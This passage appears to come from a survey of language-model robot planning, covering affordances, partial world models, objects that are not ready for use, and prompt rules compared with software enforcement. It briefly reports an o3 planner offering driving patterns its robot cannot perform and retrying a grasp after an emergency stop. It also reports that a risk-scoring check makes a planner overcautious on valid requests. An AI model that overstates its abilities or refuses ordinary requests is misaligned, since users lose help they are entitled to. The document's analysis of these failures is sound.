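Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *CarryOn*, the most recent of these systems, around an existing vision-language-action model. Its planner can include looking at the scene as a step in the plan. If the robot finds that a remembered location is out of date, the planner must correct the memory, and a program sends back any plan that omits the correction. AutoGPT+P's loop lacked this kind of check.

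When a second model judges from the camera images that a step has failed, CarryOn suspends the robot's usual controller and runs a recovery skill. If the robot has dropped an object, the skill finds it, grasps it and checks the gripper's width to confirm it is holding something. In simulation, testers moved an object 12 centimetres after the robot had lifted it. The controller alone finished 26 of 200 episodes, and adding the basic recovery skill raised the number to 58. A language model then studied some of the failures and revised the skill, and the robot retried the failed episodes. After two such rounds, the robot had finished 160 episodes in total. The reported rise from 13% to 80% therefore compares one attempt with up to three. On a real robot, with a person taking the object away, successes rose from 3 of 20 to 9 with the basic skill, and to 18 with a revised skill that allowed three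 grasps.

CarryOn also records what each user will accept. In one demonstration, a vegetarian user asked for food, and the robot's memory listed a carrot under a lid. The robot lifted the lid, found meat, corrected its memory and declined to serve anything.

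## Using affordances to narrow a robot's search

The classical planner inside AutoGPT+P relies on written rules for what each action does. Where nobody has written such rules, a robot can test plans before it moves by using a world model, a program that predicts the state an action will lead to. A language model can serve as the world model. Given a description of a table and the action "put the red block on the blue block", it describes the table afterwards. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, traces the approach to 2023 systems such as RAP, in which one language model both reasoned about what to do and predicted the results. A model with 33 billion parameters that searched this way beat GPT-4, which reasoned without search, on block-stacking puzzles.

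But a search needs many predictions, and each one takes time and may be wrong. *GATS* (2026) estimates that using a language model throughout a search takes roughly one call for every step of every trial run. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose first asking the language model which actions are possible, then having it predict results only for those. They call this a partial world model because it covers only some combinations of state and action.

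### When an action counts as possible

The definition goes back to Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, who gave each action an intent, meaning the result it is supposed to have. A coffee machine affords making coffee because using it produces coffee, even for someone who is about to go to bed and doesn't want any. Gibson's postbox works the same way. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, extended the idea to actions that take several steps, such as a taxi driving to a passenger and picking her up. The 2026 paper uses this later version. A set of affordances AF consists of pairs of a state s and an action o, and every pair must satisfy

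d(P_I(τ | s, o), P_truth(τ | s, o)) ≤ ζ

Here τ is a course of events from the start of the action to its end. P_I gives the probability of each course of events if the action goes as intended, and P_truth gives its real probability. The distance between the two is d, and ζ is the largest distance allowed. If a robot runs its "pick up block" action with its hand right beside a block, the block ends up in the gripper, so the action is an affordance. The same action is not an affordance when the hand is across the room, because the gripper closes without the block in it.

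The 2026 paper leaves the choice of distance d open, but the two earlier ones used half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the intent is for the block always to end up in the gripper, and only the outcome counts. If the nearby hand succeeds nine times in ten, the distance is ½ × (|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1. From across the room, where the hand always fails, the distance is 1. With a threshold ζ of 0.2, only the nearby grasp qualifies. In a simple case like this, the distance equals the chance of failure, so the definition amounts to SayCan's success score with a cut-off.

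Khetarpal and colleagues tested different cut-offs in 2020 on grids where an agent's moves sometimes failed. Planning with affordances was much faster on large grids, but a strict cut-off could remove moves the agent needed. An intermediate cut-off worked best when the agent had little data to learn from.

### Affordances for one task or for many

A robot that does several jobs needs to know which affordances it can carry over from one to the next. Khetarpal and colleagues call an affordance robust if it rarely fails the test above when someone draws a task T at random from the range of tasks:

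P(d(P_I, P_truth) ≥ ζ | T) ≤ δ

The robot can pick up a red block that has nothing on top of it, whether the job is to build a tower, clear the table or sort by colour. It can place one block inside another only in the few tasks that include a hollow block of the right size.

Another of their examples is less convincing. They class stacking a red block on a blue one as specific to certain tasks, partly because stacking would be useless if the job were to put all the blocks in a box. But being useless only makes the action unwanted, and an action can be possible without being wanted, as the coffee machine example shows.

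The team's system uses a list of affordances to determine which actions are possible and a reward function to score their usefulness. This reverses SayCan's arrangement, in which the language model scored usefulness.

### Counting the branches

Removing actions shortens a robot's search greatly because the saving multiplies at every step. If only one sequence of L actions reaches the goal, a robot choosing at random from n actions needs nᴸ attempts on average. If it chooses from a shorter list of k actions that includes all those it needs, the average falls to kᴸ. For a five-step task, cutting the list from 20 actions to four reduces the average from 20⁵ = 3,200,000 attempts to 4⁵ = 1,024.

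If the list omits one of the needed actions, however, the robot will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore propose a correction, in which the program occasionally tries an action that is not on the list. With ε as the chance of doing so at any step, the probabilities are

each listed action: (1 − ε) ÷ k  
each unlisted action: ε ÷ (n − k)

The best value of ε depends on how many needed actions are missing, which nobody knows beforehand. An adaptive version picks ε at random before each attempt from 2L + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Applying their formulas to the invented example gives these averages:

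| Way of choosing | Attempts if the list is complete | Attempts if it lacks one needed action |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 actions | 3,200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Only the 4 listed | 1,024 | Never succeeds |
| Corrected, ε = 0.1 | About 1,700 | About 62,000 |
| Adaptive | About 5,300 | About 135,000 |

One of the paper's two theorems is that, on each task, the adaptive version needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed ε for that task. For five steps (L = 5), that factor is about 35, though the actual factor in this example is much lower. The theorem assumes that the list is far shorter than the full set of actions and that each attempt is random, with nothing learned from earlier failures. It does not address whether a language model can write a good list. In the paper's experiments, the search tried only listed actions, so this guarantee did not apply.

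### What an agent's choices reveal

The other theorem shows that if an agent already plans well, its choices contain a partial world model. The proof, adapted from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent a choice between two tasks. For example, both tasks might involve trying to pick up a block 10 times, with one requiring at most k successes and the other requiring more than k. If the grasp works 70% of the time, a good planner chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. An observer who sees the switch at 7 out of 10 can infer a success rate of about 70%.

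The theorem limits the error of such estimates:

P(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + x) ≤ ρⁿˣ ÷ (1 − ρ)

φ = ½ × √((1 + ζ) ÷ (n × (1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2 × √(δ × (1 − δ))

P is the true probability of a result, P̂ is the estimate, n is the number of repetitions and x is any extra margin of error. ζ is how far the agent's chance of completing a task may fall below the best possible, and δ limits how often it falls further. With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate has at most a 3% chance of being wrong by more than about 0.105. This standard is demanding because a task with 100 repetitions has 201 parts in the proof.

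The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a robot that can break a glass. It further assumes that at least two actions are possible in some state, that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that its lapses on different tasks are independent.

None of this establishes that a particular language model predicts well. Khetarpal and colleagues did not check whether the model in their experiments meets these conditions, and they prompted it for predictions rather than inferring them from its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof recovers a world model from the agent's choices but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results doesn't need a world model.

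### Blocks on a simulated table

The experiments used a simulated robot arm with three, five or seven blocks and the instruction to move the blocks close to each other. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the language model only as pre-trained and limited to text. They gave it four handwritten rules for listing possible actions. One rule said a block can be moved only if it is present and has nothing on top of it, and the others covered where a block may go. Guided by four worked examples, the model then predicted the result of each action tried in the search.

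The search was limited to four simulations. Each began with an untried action and continued at random through at most 10 states, looking for one with a reward of 10. The team compared this with a "full model", which predicted results without first narrowing the actions, and with a version in which a program supplied the correct list of actions. The reported results are averages over four runs.

| Blocks | Method | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
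|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full model | 0.0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| 3 | Language model's list | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| 3 | Program's list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |
| 5 | Full model | 0.087 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| 5 | Language model's list | 0.224 | 2.2 | 40 | 5 |

With three blocks, the full model never completed the task within the limit, while the robot using the language model's list took five steps on average. The correct list reduced the average to two, so mistakes in the language model's list probably account for most of the remaining gap.

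The method did not reduce the number of calls to the language model, although the cost of those calls was one reason for developing it. Four simulations of 10 states would account for the full model's 40 calls, and writing the list takes more calls. *GATS* stores predictions so that the search doesn't have to generate the same one twice.

The paper says that affordances reduce the branching factor, the number of actions the search considers at each step, but gives no before-and-after figures. The team also didn't test an equally short list of arbitrary actions, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from shortening the list and how much from choosing the correct actions.

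The same four rules also helped with more blocks. When the robot acted on the results of its search, its average reward with five blocks rose from 0.79 to 1.56. With seven blocks it rose from −0.84 to 0.21, but the four runs varied so much that 0.21 can't be distinguished from zero.

### When the list is wrong

In a separate test, Khetarpal and colleagues eliminated prediction errors by using the simulator itself as the world model. The robot had to stack three blocks, and a program supplied affordances whose accuracy the team varied. With a fixed search budget, more accurate affordances led to better results, and wrong ones led to what the team calls catastrophic failure. This may be because a missing action can put the goal out of reach and useless actions lengthen the search. In the earlier count, adding four useless actions to a list of four raises the average from 1,024 attempts to 32,768.

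It therefore matters whether a language model can write the list. *ACPBench Hard*, a set of open-ended planning questions, found that the models it tested lacked the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a given state. Newer models are probably better at this, since some now solve long PDDL problems unaided, which requires tracking preconditions.

Removing actions because they look unpromising is risky too. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *PAC-CF* with a game in which the player must make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. Dividing 8 by 8 leaves 4, 7 and 1, and 4 × (7 − 1) = 24. If a language model ranks that move third of three and the program keeps only the top two, the program loses the solution. In route-planning problems with 50 stops, keeping the four highest-scoring options removed the best one at 64.4% of the decision points they class as conflicts.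 Each option's score was an average of 16, but averaging doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time. They instead propose keeping every option whose score is within a tested margin of the highest.

*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) protects against omissions by adding actions to the language model's list. The robot has to reach things hidden on a crowded shelf. With 16 objects and four ways to move each, it has 64 possible actions at every step. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests a few objects and a direction, and a program adds some fallback actions based on the layout, such as pulling forward the object in front of the target. The system then uses a learned world model to search two moves ahead. It succeeded in 80.8% of simulated trials, compared with 72.8% for the best alternative, and in 12 of 20 trials on a real robot. In simulation, poor selection by the search caused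 only 1.6% of attempts to fail, while mistakes about what was hidden on the shelf caused 7.6% to fail.

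## Objects that cannot be used yet

Some affordances depend on an object's current state. A microwave affords heating food, but not while it is already in use. A fixed table like AutoGPT+P's can't record such changes, and *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) criticises static labels of this kind, such as "a drawer is openable". *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) records an object's state separately from its affordance. In its example, a robot fetching a library book has no clear route. A nearby cabinet is openable but currently closed, and the robot works out that opening it would provide a route, so it asks someone to open it.

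A robot with such a record still has to detect what state each object is in. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced DynAfford, a simulated household test of this ability, and a software module, also called ADAPT, that helps existing agents with it.

### An older test with the objects changed

Chen and colleagues built DynAfford from *ALFRED*, by Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019). In ALFRED, an agent receives an instruction such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker" and carries it out in a simulated home, seeing only what its camera shows. To produce demonstrations, Shridhar and colleagues wrote the rules of the home in PDDL and used a classical planner with complete information about the room to find the steps.

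DynAfford keeps this format, but in some episodes an object needed for the task starts out unusable. An appliance is busy, or a pan, plate or cloth is dirty, and the instruction doesn't mention it. Chen and colleagues added cleanliness to the PDDL rules so that the planner's demonstrations would include washing, and kept only the tasks the planner could still solve. They also gave the agents a "wait" action.

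Dynamic episodes include at least one object that is not ready for use, whereas static episodes have none. "Dynamic" is a strong word for this, since the object is unusable from the start, and the only change the paper describes that the agent doesn't cause is a busy appliance becoming free.

The test has 1,081 tasks in rooms that also appear in the training data ("seen" rooms) and 995 in four rooms that do not ("unseen" rooms). The 995 tasks are different wordings of 223 demonstrations, so they are not 995 independent tests. The paper opens with the example of a dirty cloth, but none of the dynamic tasks in unseen rooms involves one.

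DynAfford treats impossible and improper actions alike. An agent can't open the microwave while it is busy, so the affordance is temporarily absent. The agent can put a dirty cloth in a drawer, but the test counts the cloth as unusable because its designers decided that cloths should be clean before anyone puts them away. Most people would agree with this rule, but some don't follow it.

The one goal the paper prints in full is also too loose. It requires that a clean container of the right type exist and that the object be in a container of that type, but it doesn't require the two containers to be the same. If the scoring follows the printed goal, an agent could pass by washing one plate and serving the food on another, dirty one.

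### How ADAPT decides to wait

ADAPT works alongside an existing agent and intervenes just before certain actions. Chen and colleagues specify in advance which kinds of object can become unusable, such as microwaves and cloths, and ADAPT checks only those. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B first checks whether the object is in view. A version of the same model then receives three pictures side by side: a usable example, an unusable example and the current view. Chen and colleagues trained this version on labelled images from the simulator using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

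The accompanying text defines the visual cues for the model. For microwaves, a dark interior means "available" and a yellow light means "occupied". For other objects, a single colour means clean and stains mean dirty. The light is a signifier in Norman's sense, and the model only has to detect it because a person has already explained its meaning.

If the object is unusable, a language model chooses what to do from a list of 17 actions. For a busy appliance, the question includes the phrase "occupied and unavailable for now", and the list includes "Wait". For a dirty object, the question is which action would clean it, and the list includes "CleanObject". Chen and colleagues describe this step as commonsense inference, but most of the inference is already in the wording of the questions.

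The agent then either waits and checks again from time to time, or puts down anything it is carrying and cleans the object. Afterwards it returns to the postponed action. An earlier system, *CAPE* (2022), also asked a language model for a corrective step, but only after an unmet precondition had caused an error.

### An egg and a busy microwave

The paper follows one episode in detail. The agent, CAPEAM, is told to microwave an egg and place it on the countertop, but the microwave is busy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe CAPEAM in *Context-Aware Planning and Environment-Aware Memory for Instruction Following Embodied Agents*.

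On its own, CAPEAM goes to the microwave and tries to open it, but the action fails. It then turns right and back left, over and over. The microwave becomes free during this time, but CAPEAM has no memory of the failed action and never tries again. The episode ends after 797 steps with none of the three goal conditions met. Kim and colleagues designed CAPEAM's memory for object states to track changes the agent makes itself, so that it doesn't move the same apple twice.

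With ADAPT, the agent sees that the microwave is occupied, stores "open the microwave" as a pending action and waits. When the agent checks again later and the microwave is free, it opens the door, puts in the egg and finishes the task in 206 steps.

ADAPT can also cause a task to fail. In another episode, the agent had to cook a potato and the microwave was free. CAPEAM alone finished in 96 steps. With ADAPT, the vision model failed to recognise the microwave because only half of it was in view. The agent turned away, mistook a dishwasher for the microwave, judged it occupied and waited. It then tried to open the dishwasher, and the task failed.

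In a timing comparison, using ADAPT raised the total time from 72.6 to 210.8 seconds, including 32.8 seconds for startup. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to extra waiting and cleaning, but the number of steps rose only from 358 to 371.

### Success in unseen rooms

Chen and colleagues added ADAPT to CAPEAM and to FILM, an agent from 2021. They also tested SayCan and *LLM-Planner* (2022), which has a language model revise its plan based on what the agent perceives. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in unseen rooms.

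| Agent | All 995 tasks | 502 static tasks | 493 dynamic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM-Planner | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| FILM | 9.3% | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 16.2% | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| CAPEAM | 19.4% | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 21.1% | 38.2% | 3.7% |

SayCan scored zero on tasks with objects that could not be used yet, but this is little evidence of how it handles such objects, because it also failed every task in which everything was usable. The researchers had given it correct information about which objects were visible, but that information could not show whether a microwave was busy or free.

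CAPEAM's drop from 37.1% to 1.4% is more informative, though the two sets of tasks are not matched. They involve different mixes of objects, and a dynamic task often has extra steps where an agent can fail, such as taking a pan to the sink.

The results contradict the paper's statement that ADAPT was active only in dynamic episodes. If it had been inactive in static episodes, the static scores would have stayed the same. But in unseen rooms, FILM's static successes rose from 84 to 108, which accounts for 24 of its 68 extra successes there. In seen rooms, its static successes fell from 29 to 23. The potato episode was static too. So part of the overall gain did not come from handling unusable objects, and the paper doesn't explain what caused it.

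### Seeing the state or planning around it

Chen and colleagues also compared ADAPT with a hand-written rule that reads the true state of every object from the simulator. On dynamic tasks in unseen rooms, they report success rates of 6.2% for CAPEAM alone, 27.7% with ADAPT and 46.2% with the rule. They conclude that the main difficulty is seeing what state an object is in, not planning.

These figures don't match the 1.4% and 3.7% in the full results. They correspond to 4, 18 and 30 successes out of 65 tasks, and no whole number of successes out of the full 493 dynamic tasks would produce any of them. The comparison therefore seems to cover a small subset that the paper doesn't identify. CAPEAM with ADAPT also solved 18 tasks in the full set. If the 65 tasks came from the same run, they include every task it solved, which would make them a very favourable sample.

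Even if the comparison is sound, it supports only part of the conclusion. Giving CAPEAM the true object states added 12 successes, so perception errors clearly matter, but 35 of the 65 tasks still failed. Poor planning is unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers gave CAPEAM the correct subgoals, which removed most of the planning. CAPEAM completes only 37% of tasks in unseen rooms when every object is usable, so many of the 35 failures probably came from ordinary trouble finding, reaching or handling objects.

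A test of planning alone would have to remove the need for perception. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) comes closer to this with household tasks that have hidden constraints. When a plan violates a constraint, the agent receives feedback about it and has to plan again while respecting all the constraints it has learned so far.

There is stronger evidence that recognizing an object's state from images is hard. ADAPT's trained vision model judged 95.6% of microwaves correctly but only 75.4% of objects overall. In *STATUS Bench*, Ukai and Kurita (2025) asked vision-language models to identify an object's state, pick the matching image and name the change between two images. Most open-weight models did no better than chance at getting all three right.

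Training and example pictures both helped ADAPT. Success fell from 27.7% to 16.1% with the untrained version of LLaVA, and to 6.2%, the same as having no module, when Chen and colleagues also removed the example pictures. (The 16.1% would fit 9 successes out of 56 but no whole number out of 65, so it may come from a different set of tasks.)

GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model from 2024, did worse than the small trained model. With GPT-4o judging the pictures, CAPEAM completed 1.4% of dynamic tasks in unseen rooms, no more than it did without ADAPT. The published total for GPT-4o across all unseen-room tasks is 20.9%, but its static and dynamic results imply 19.5%. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on images from the same simulator. It shows that training on these particular lights and stains helps, but not that small models are generally better at judging what an object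 can be used for.

### Why familiar rooms looked harder

Agents usually do better in rooms they know from training, but in DynAfford, CAPEAM completed 9.3% of tasks in seen rooms and 19.4% in unseen ones. This may be because the seen-room set has a larger share of unusable objects. Dynamic episodes make up 80% of its tasks, compared with 50% in the unseen-room set.

An agent's total is an average of its static and dynamic scores, weighted by the share of each. For CAPEAM in seen rooms:

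0.198 × 37.9% + 0.802 × 2.2% = 9.3%

With the proportions of the unseen rooms, the same two scores give

0.505 × 37.9% + 0.495 × 2.2% = 20.2%

| Agent | Seen rooms, as published | Seen rooms, with the unseen rooms' proportions | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM | 9.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 10.8% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| FILM | 2.8% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 4.6% | 7.0% | 16.2% |

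The different proportions explain the whole gap for CAPEAM, more than half of it for FILM, but only about a fifth for FILM with ADAPT. One possible reason is that appliances make up 32% of the dynamic tasks in unseen rooms and 15% in seen rooms. The vision model was best at judging microwaves, and waiting for one to finish is easier than washing a plate. This is a guess, because the paper gives no success rates by type of object.

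### Newer models and a different remedy

Chen and colleagues did not test any frontier models from 2026, which are much better at ordinary household tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 157 planning tasks, some of them from ALFRED. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Anthropic's Fable 63.7%, while the three models with publicly available weights completed between 19% and 31%. These results can't be compared with DynAfford's because the tasks and controls were different, and the tasks did not deliberately include objects that were unready for use, such as a dirty pan. However, Huang and colleagues did find that agents sometimes stopped before an object had reached the required state.

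Another approach is to train the planner itself on disruptions and failures. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Supervision*, used a simulator in which a program closes cabinets, moves objects or makes an action fail during the task. GPT-5.4 proposed each step, and a checker with access to the simulator's true state corrected the bad ones. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3VL-4B, on the corrected records, including recoveries from failure. The model's success rate rose from 33.3% to 76.2% when it was tested without the checker on 21 combinations of task and scene held back from training.

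## Two robots given their affordances in writing

AutoGPT+P kept its affordances in a table for a classical planner, and ADAPT used a vision model trained to recognise dirty plates and busy microwaves. Describing the objects in a prompt and letting a language model plan from the description takes less work. A team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tried this on two robots and reported the results in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* in February 2026. The team included Joachim Hertzberg, whose earlier robot had planned with regions marked "liftable".

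One robot, Mobipick, has wheels and a single arm with a camera at the end. It worked indoors among three tables that held a screwdriver, a power drill, a multimeter, a relay and a blue box. The other, Valdemar, is a farm robot that drives between points and scans plants. The abstract of *Agentic AI for Robot Control* describes both as physical platforms, but the project page labels all three Valdemar experiments as simulations.

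### The prompt and the permitted calls

The planner, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3, had four software tools. One returned the known facts about the surroundings, such as which object was on which table. Another checked for events, such as an emergency stop or a remark from the user. A third let the model write down its reasoning without moving the robot. The last carried out one skill at a time. Mobipick had eight skills: move the arm, navigate, perceive, pick, place, insert, speak and listen. The robot's existing software handled vision and movement.

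DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record* for Mobipick's planner reproduces the whole prompt, which describes the robot and its rules, then gives 18 worked examples and two past failures to avoid. The "Affordances" section has only two entries. The power drill is heavy and can drill holes or drive screws, and the box can carry several objects if they are not heavy. The screwdriver has no entry, perhaps because any language model's training already covers what a screwdriver is for.

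Much of what Gibson would have called an affordance appears elsewhere in the prompt. For example, Mobipick can't look at a table while holding a loaded box, because pointing the camera at the table turns the box upside down. Under "Heuristics", the prompt lists which skills almost always succeed, which often succeed and which often fail. Picking often succeeds, except with the relay and the screwdriver, which are "hard to grasp". These ratings are a verbal version of SayCan's success score, but o3 had to take them into account without a formula.

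### A screwdriver or a power drill

In the study's second experiment, the user told Mobipick to "pick any tool I can use to screw with". The robot looked at a table and found the screwdriver and the power drill. o3 received them only as names in a list of facts, without a picture, and chose the screwdriver because it was lighter. The arm's planned motion would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop.

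o3 received the stop as an event, worked out that the arm could no longer move, and waited for the user to release the stop. Then it tried to pick up the screwdriver again. The user interrupted and asked for the power drill. o3 found this message at its next event check and changed its plan, and the robot picked up the drill.

Mobipick has trouble grasping screwdrivers, but o3 didn't use this fact, which the prompt mentions once, in half a line. The prompt gives more space to the drill's weight, which makes the drill slip from the gripper when the arm moves into position to look at a table and rules out carrying it in the box. But the user had only asked the robot to pick something up, and for that the grasp mattered more than the weight. Preferring the lighter tool makes sense for people, who can grasp a screwdriver more easily than Mobipick can.

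The prompt may also have led to the second attempt. In one of its worked examples, an emergency stop interrupts the robot just before it picks up a screwdriver. Once the user releases the stop, the robot successfully picks up the same screwdriver. The event in that example gives no reason for the stop. If the real event also gave no reason, o3 had no information identifying the screwdriver as the problem.

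The paper calls the choice a mismatch between the affordances in the prompt and the model's reasoning, but the team's April 2026 slides for *Agentic AI for Robot Control* list it as a success in handling an ambiguous request. A screwdriver does turn screws, so the choice would count as correct under an answer key that ignored the robot's hand. The paper recounts only this episode, so it is unclear how often o3 would choose the same way.

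### What the written rules achieved

Written rules worked better in the third experiment. A box on table 3 held a multimeter, and the user wanted the box moved to table 2. The prompt forbade placing anything on a table the robot hadn't looked at, and the robot couldn't look while holding a loaded box. Mobipick drove to table 2 and checked the surface before fetching the box. A greedy planner like SayCan could easily have picked up the box first.

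However, the prompt's list of past failures describes this same task, with the same tables and multimeter, and gives the correct order of steps. If the experiment used the published prompt, it showed that o3 could follow a correction, which is easier than working out the order unaided.

Valdemar's refusal to "Fly to Paris" raises a similar doubt. The reasons given were that the robot couldn't fly and that Paris was far outside its area. Mobipick's prompt has a worked example in which the robot declines to swim to Alaska, and Valdemar's prompt may have kept something like it.

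Moving from one robot to the other was the clearest success and took about a day. The team rewrote the prompt's description of the surroundings, affordances and actions, then connected the same software tools to Valdemar's skills. In simulation, Valdemar scanned five points without trouble. When its battery ran low during another trip, it drove back to its shelter, recharged and resumed where it had left off. It recharged to 80, 90 or 100% in different runs because nobody had specified a level.

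Other instructions had less effect. Mobipick sometimes put things on a table without checking for free space, although the prompt forbids this in its instructions, its heuristics and its list of past failures. The prompt also requires regular event checks and, in capital letters, forbids two in a row, but o3 checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession. Even regular checks would have caught some events late, because they could happen only between skills. If the battery ran low just after Valdemar had set off on a long drive, the robot would finish the drive before reacting.

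When a user asked for a somersault, the system correctly refused, then offered driving patterns that the robot couldn't perform either. At other times o3 explained how to do a task without calling any skill. The team added a second model, o4-mini, to catch this. According to DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record*, this critic reads the log and decides whether the robot has reached the goal, has made a serious attempt and got stuck, or should continue. Its instructions don't cover whether the robot chose a suitable tool.

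The study gives no success rates, only descriptions of what happened in "most runs" or "typical runs", and the team presents the experiments as a proof of concept. The team also did not measure how much the affordance text helped, and the slides list a comparison without that text as future work. In the AutoGPT+P tests, a list of affordances in the prompt had not measurably helped GPT-4.

### Advice and enforcement

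An affordance written in a prompt is advice that the model may misjudge or overlook, whereas software enforces the list of permitted calls. Valdemar had no skill for flying, so it would have stayed on the ground whatever the model wrote. The list also kept it from attempting the driving patterns it had offered. The list couldn't prevent the offer, because a robot that can speak can offer to do things it has no skill for.

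The list also couldn't protect Mobipick from the screwdriver, because "pick" was a permitted skill and the screwdriver was a permitted object. Only the person at the emergency stop prevented that collision. Advice led the robot to look at table 2 before lifting the box and let the planner tell the user why a trip to Paris was impossible, neither of which the list could do.

A program could easily enforce some of the advice. It could reject "place" unless the robot had recently looked at that table, and it could check for events after every skill rather than leaving that check to o3. Picking up the screwdriver is possible but less likely to work, so a score like SayCan's would fit better than a ban, because it could favour the drill while still allowing the screwdriver.

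In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how much enforcement can add, using OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra. In 32 simulated tasks, each run ten times, a robot arm had to move an object without touching an obstacle. When the rule was only in the prompt, the arm avoided the obstacle in 34.4% of runs. In the full system, a program outside the model rejected any route that passed too close to the obstacle, and a second component chose a safer side from which to grasp or release the object. The arm then avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of runs, and task success rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. Not all of this gain comes from enforcement, because the additions also gave the model a better way to plan routes and grasps.

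### Deciding whether to act at all

Mobipick could also have asked which tool the user wanted. The prompt allowed questions, but in most of its examples of unclear requests, the robot chooses by itself. Other models have the same tendency. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found that six models held back on only 2.6% of requests that could refer to several objects in view.

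Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, propose a check before planning begins. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the request and a summary of the home's map, then gives three scores between 0 and 1. Ambiguity (a) is high for "Go to the chair" in a home with several chairs. Hallucination (h) is high when the request mentions something that isn't there, such as a piano. Conflict (c) is high when the parts exist but don't fit together, as with a refrigerator in a bedroom. The overall risk is

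R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c

A program then applies these rules in order:

1. Reject the request if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85.
2. Ask for clarification if a is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise, go ahead if R is at most 0.30, ask if it is at most 0.70, and reject if it is higher.

The separate limits are necessary because the weighted sum can hide a serious problem. A completely ambiguous request with no other fault has a risk of exactly 0.30, so the third rule alone would let the robot go ahead. With these settings, the third rule can never reject a request that passes the first two, because the risk of such a request is at most 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.695. The rules also leave a gap, because a request with a hallucination score of 0.70 and no other fault has a risk of 0.28 and goes through. The planner that receives it can still ask or refuse.

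Sobczak and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, TRUST-NAV, which has 206 navigation requests for one flat. The robot should carry out 95 of them, ask about 41 and reject 70. All three systems below used GPT-5.4-mini. The first had a simplified map without distances, and the others could look things up in the full map. Every row except the last shows how often each system correctly chose to act, ask or reject.

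| Requests | Number | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | Planner with map tools and risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One destination | 34 | 97.1% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Several destinations | 61 | 93.4% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 78.0% | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Something that doesn't exist | 40 | 67.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Conflicting | 30 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| All | 206 | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
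| Correct plan for several destinations | 61 | 80.3% | 65.6% | 42.6% |

The risk scores helped most with ambiguous requests. The system handled 36 of 41 correctly, 12 more than the planner with map tools alone but only four more than the simple planner. For conflicting requests, it handled three more correctly than either planner.

These gains came with much worse results on ordinary requests. Caution explains only about half of the failures with several destinations, although Sobczak and colleagues attribute the poor results to it. The system went ahead with 44 of the 61 requests and planned 26 correctly and 18 wrongly. The planner with the same map tools but no risk scores went ahead with 48 and made eight wrong plans.

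More than half of the requests in TRUST-NAV are ones the robot shouldn't carry out as given, which is probably a far higher share than in a real home. If nine requests in ten were valid and each system kept its accuracy on valid and invalid requests, the simple planner would decide correctly about 93% of the time and the system with risk scores about 80%. The extra caution might still be worthwhile where a wrong action does much more harm than an unnecessary question.

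It would probably not have helped Mobipick, though. The user had asked for "any" suitable tool and both tools were on the table, so nothing in the request conflicted with the scene. All three scores should be low, because they compare the request with a map and do not measure what the gripper can hold.

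## Choosing a physical tool from a picture

Mobipick's planner chose between a screwdriver and a drill from their names alone. A multimodal model can choose from a picture of the tools, and two tests with almost the same name measure how well it does so. PhysToolBench, from October 2025, tests whether a model can identify which of the numbered objects in a picture would do a job. The hyphenated PhysTool-Bench, released by a different team in June 2026, requires the model to choose a complete set of tools in working order. The tests also differ on whether an improvised tool can count as correct.

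### The 2025 test: from naming a tool to improvising one

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models and five people. Each prompt describes a task and limits the model to the objects in the picture. The model answers with the numbers of the objects it would use, or "None" if nothing would work. The table shows one example of each kind of item, with the scores of GPT-5, the best model overall, and the weakest and strongest human participants. The item counts are calculated from the published percentages.

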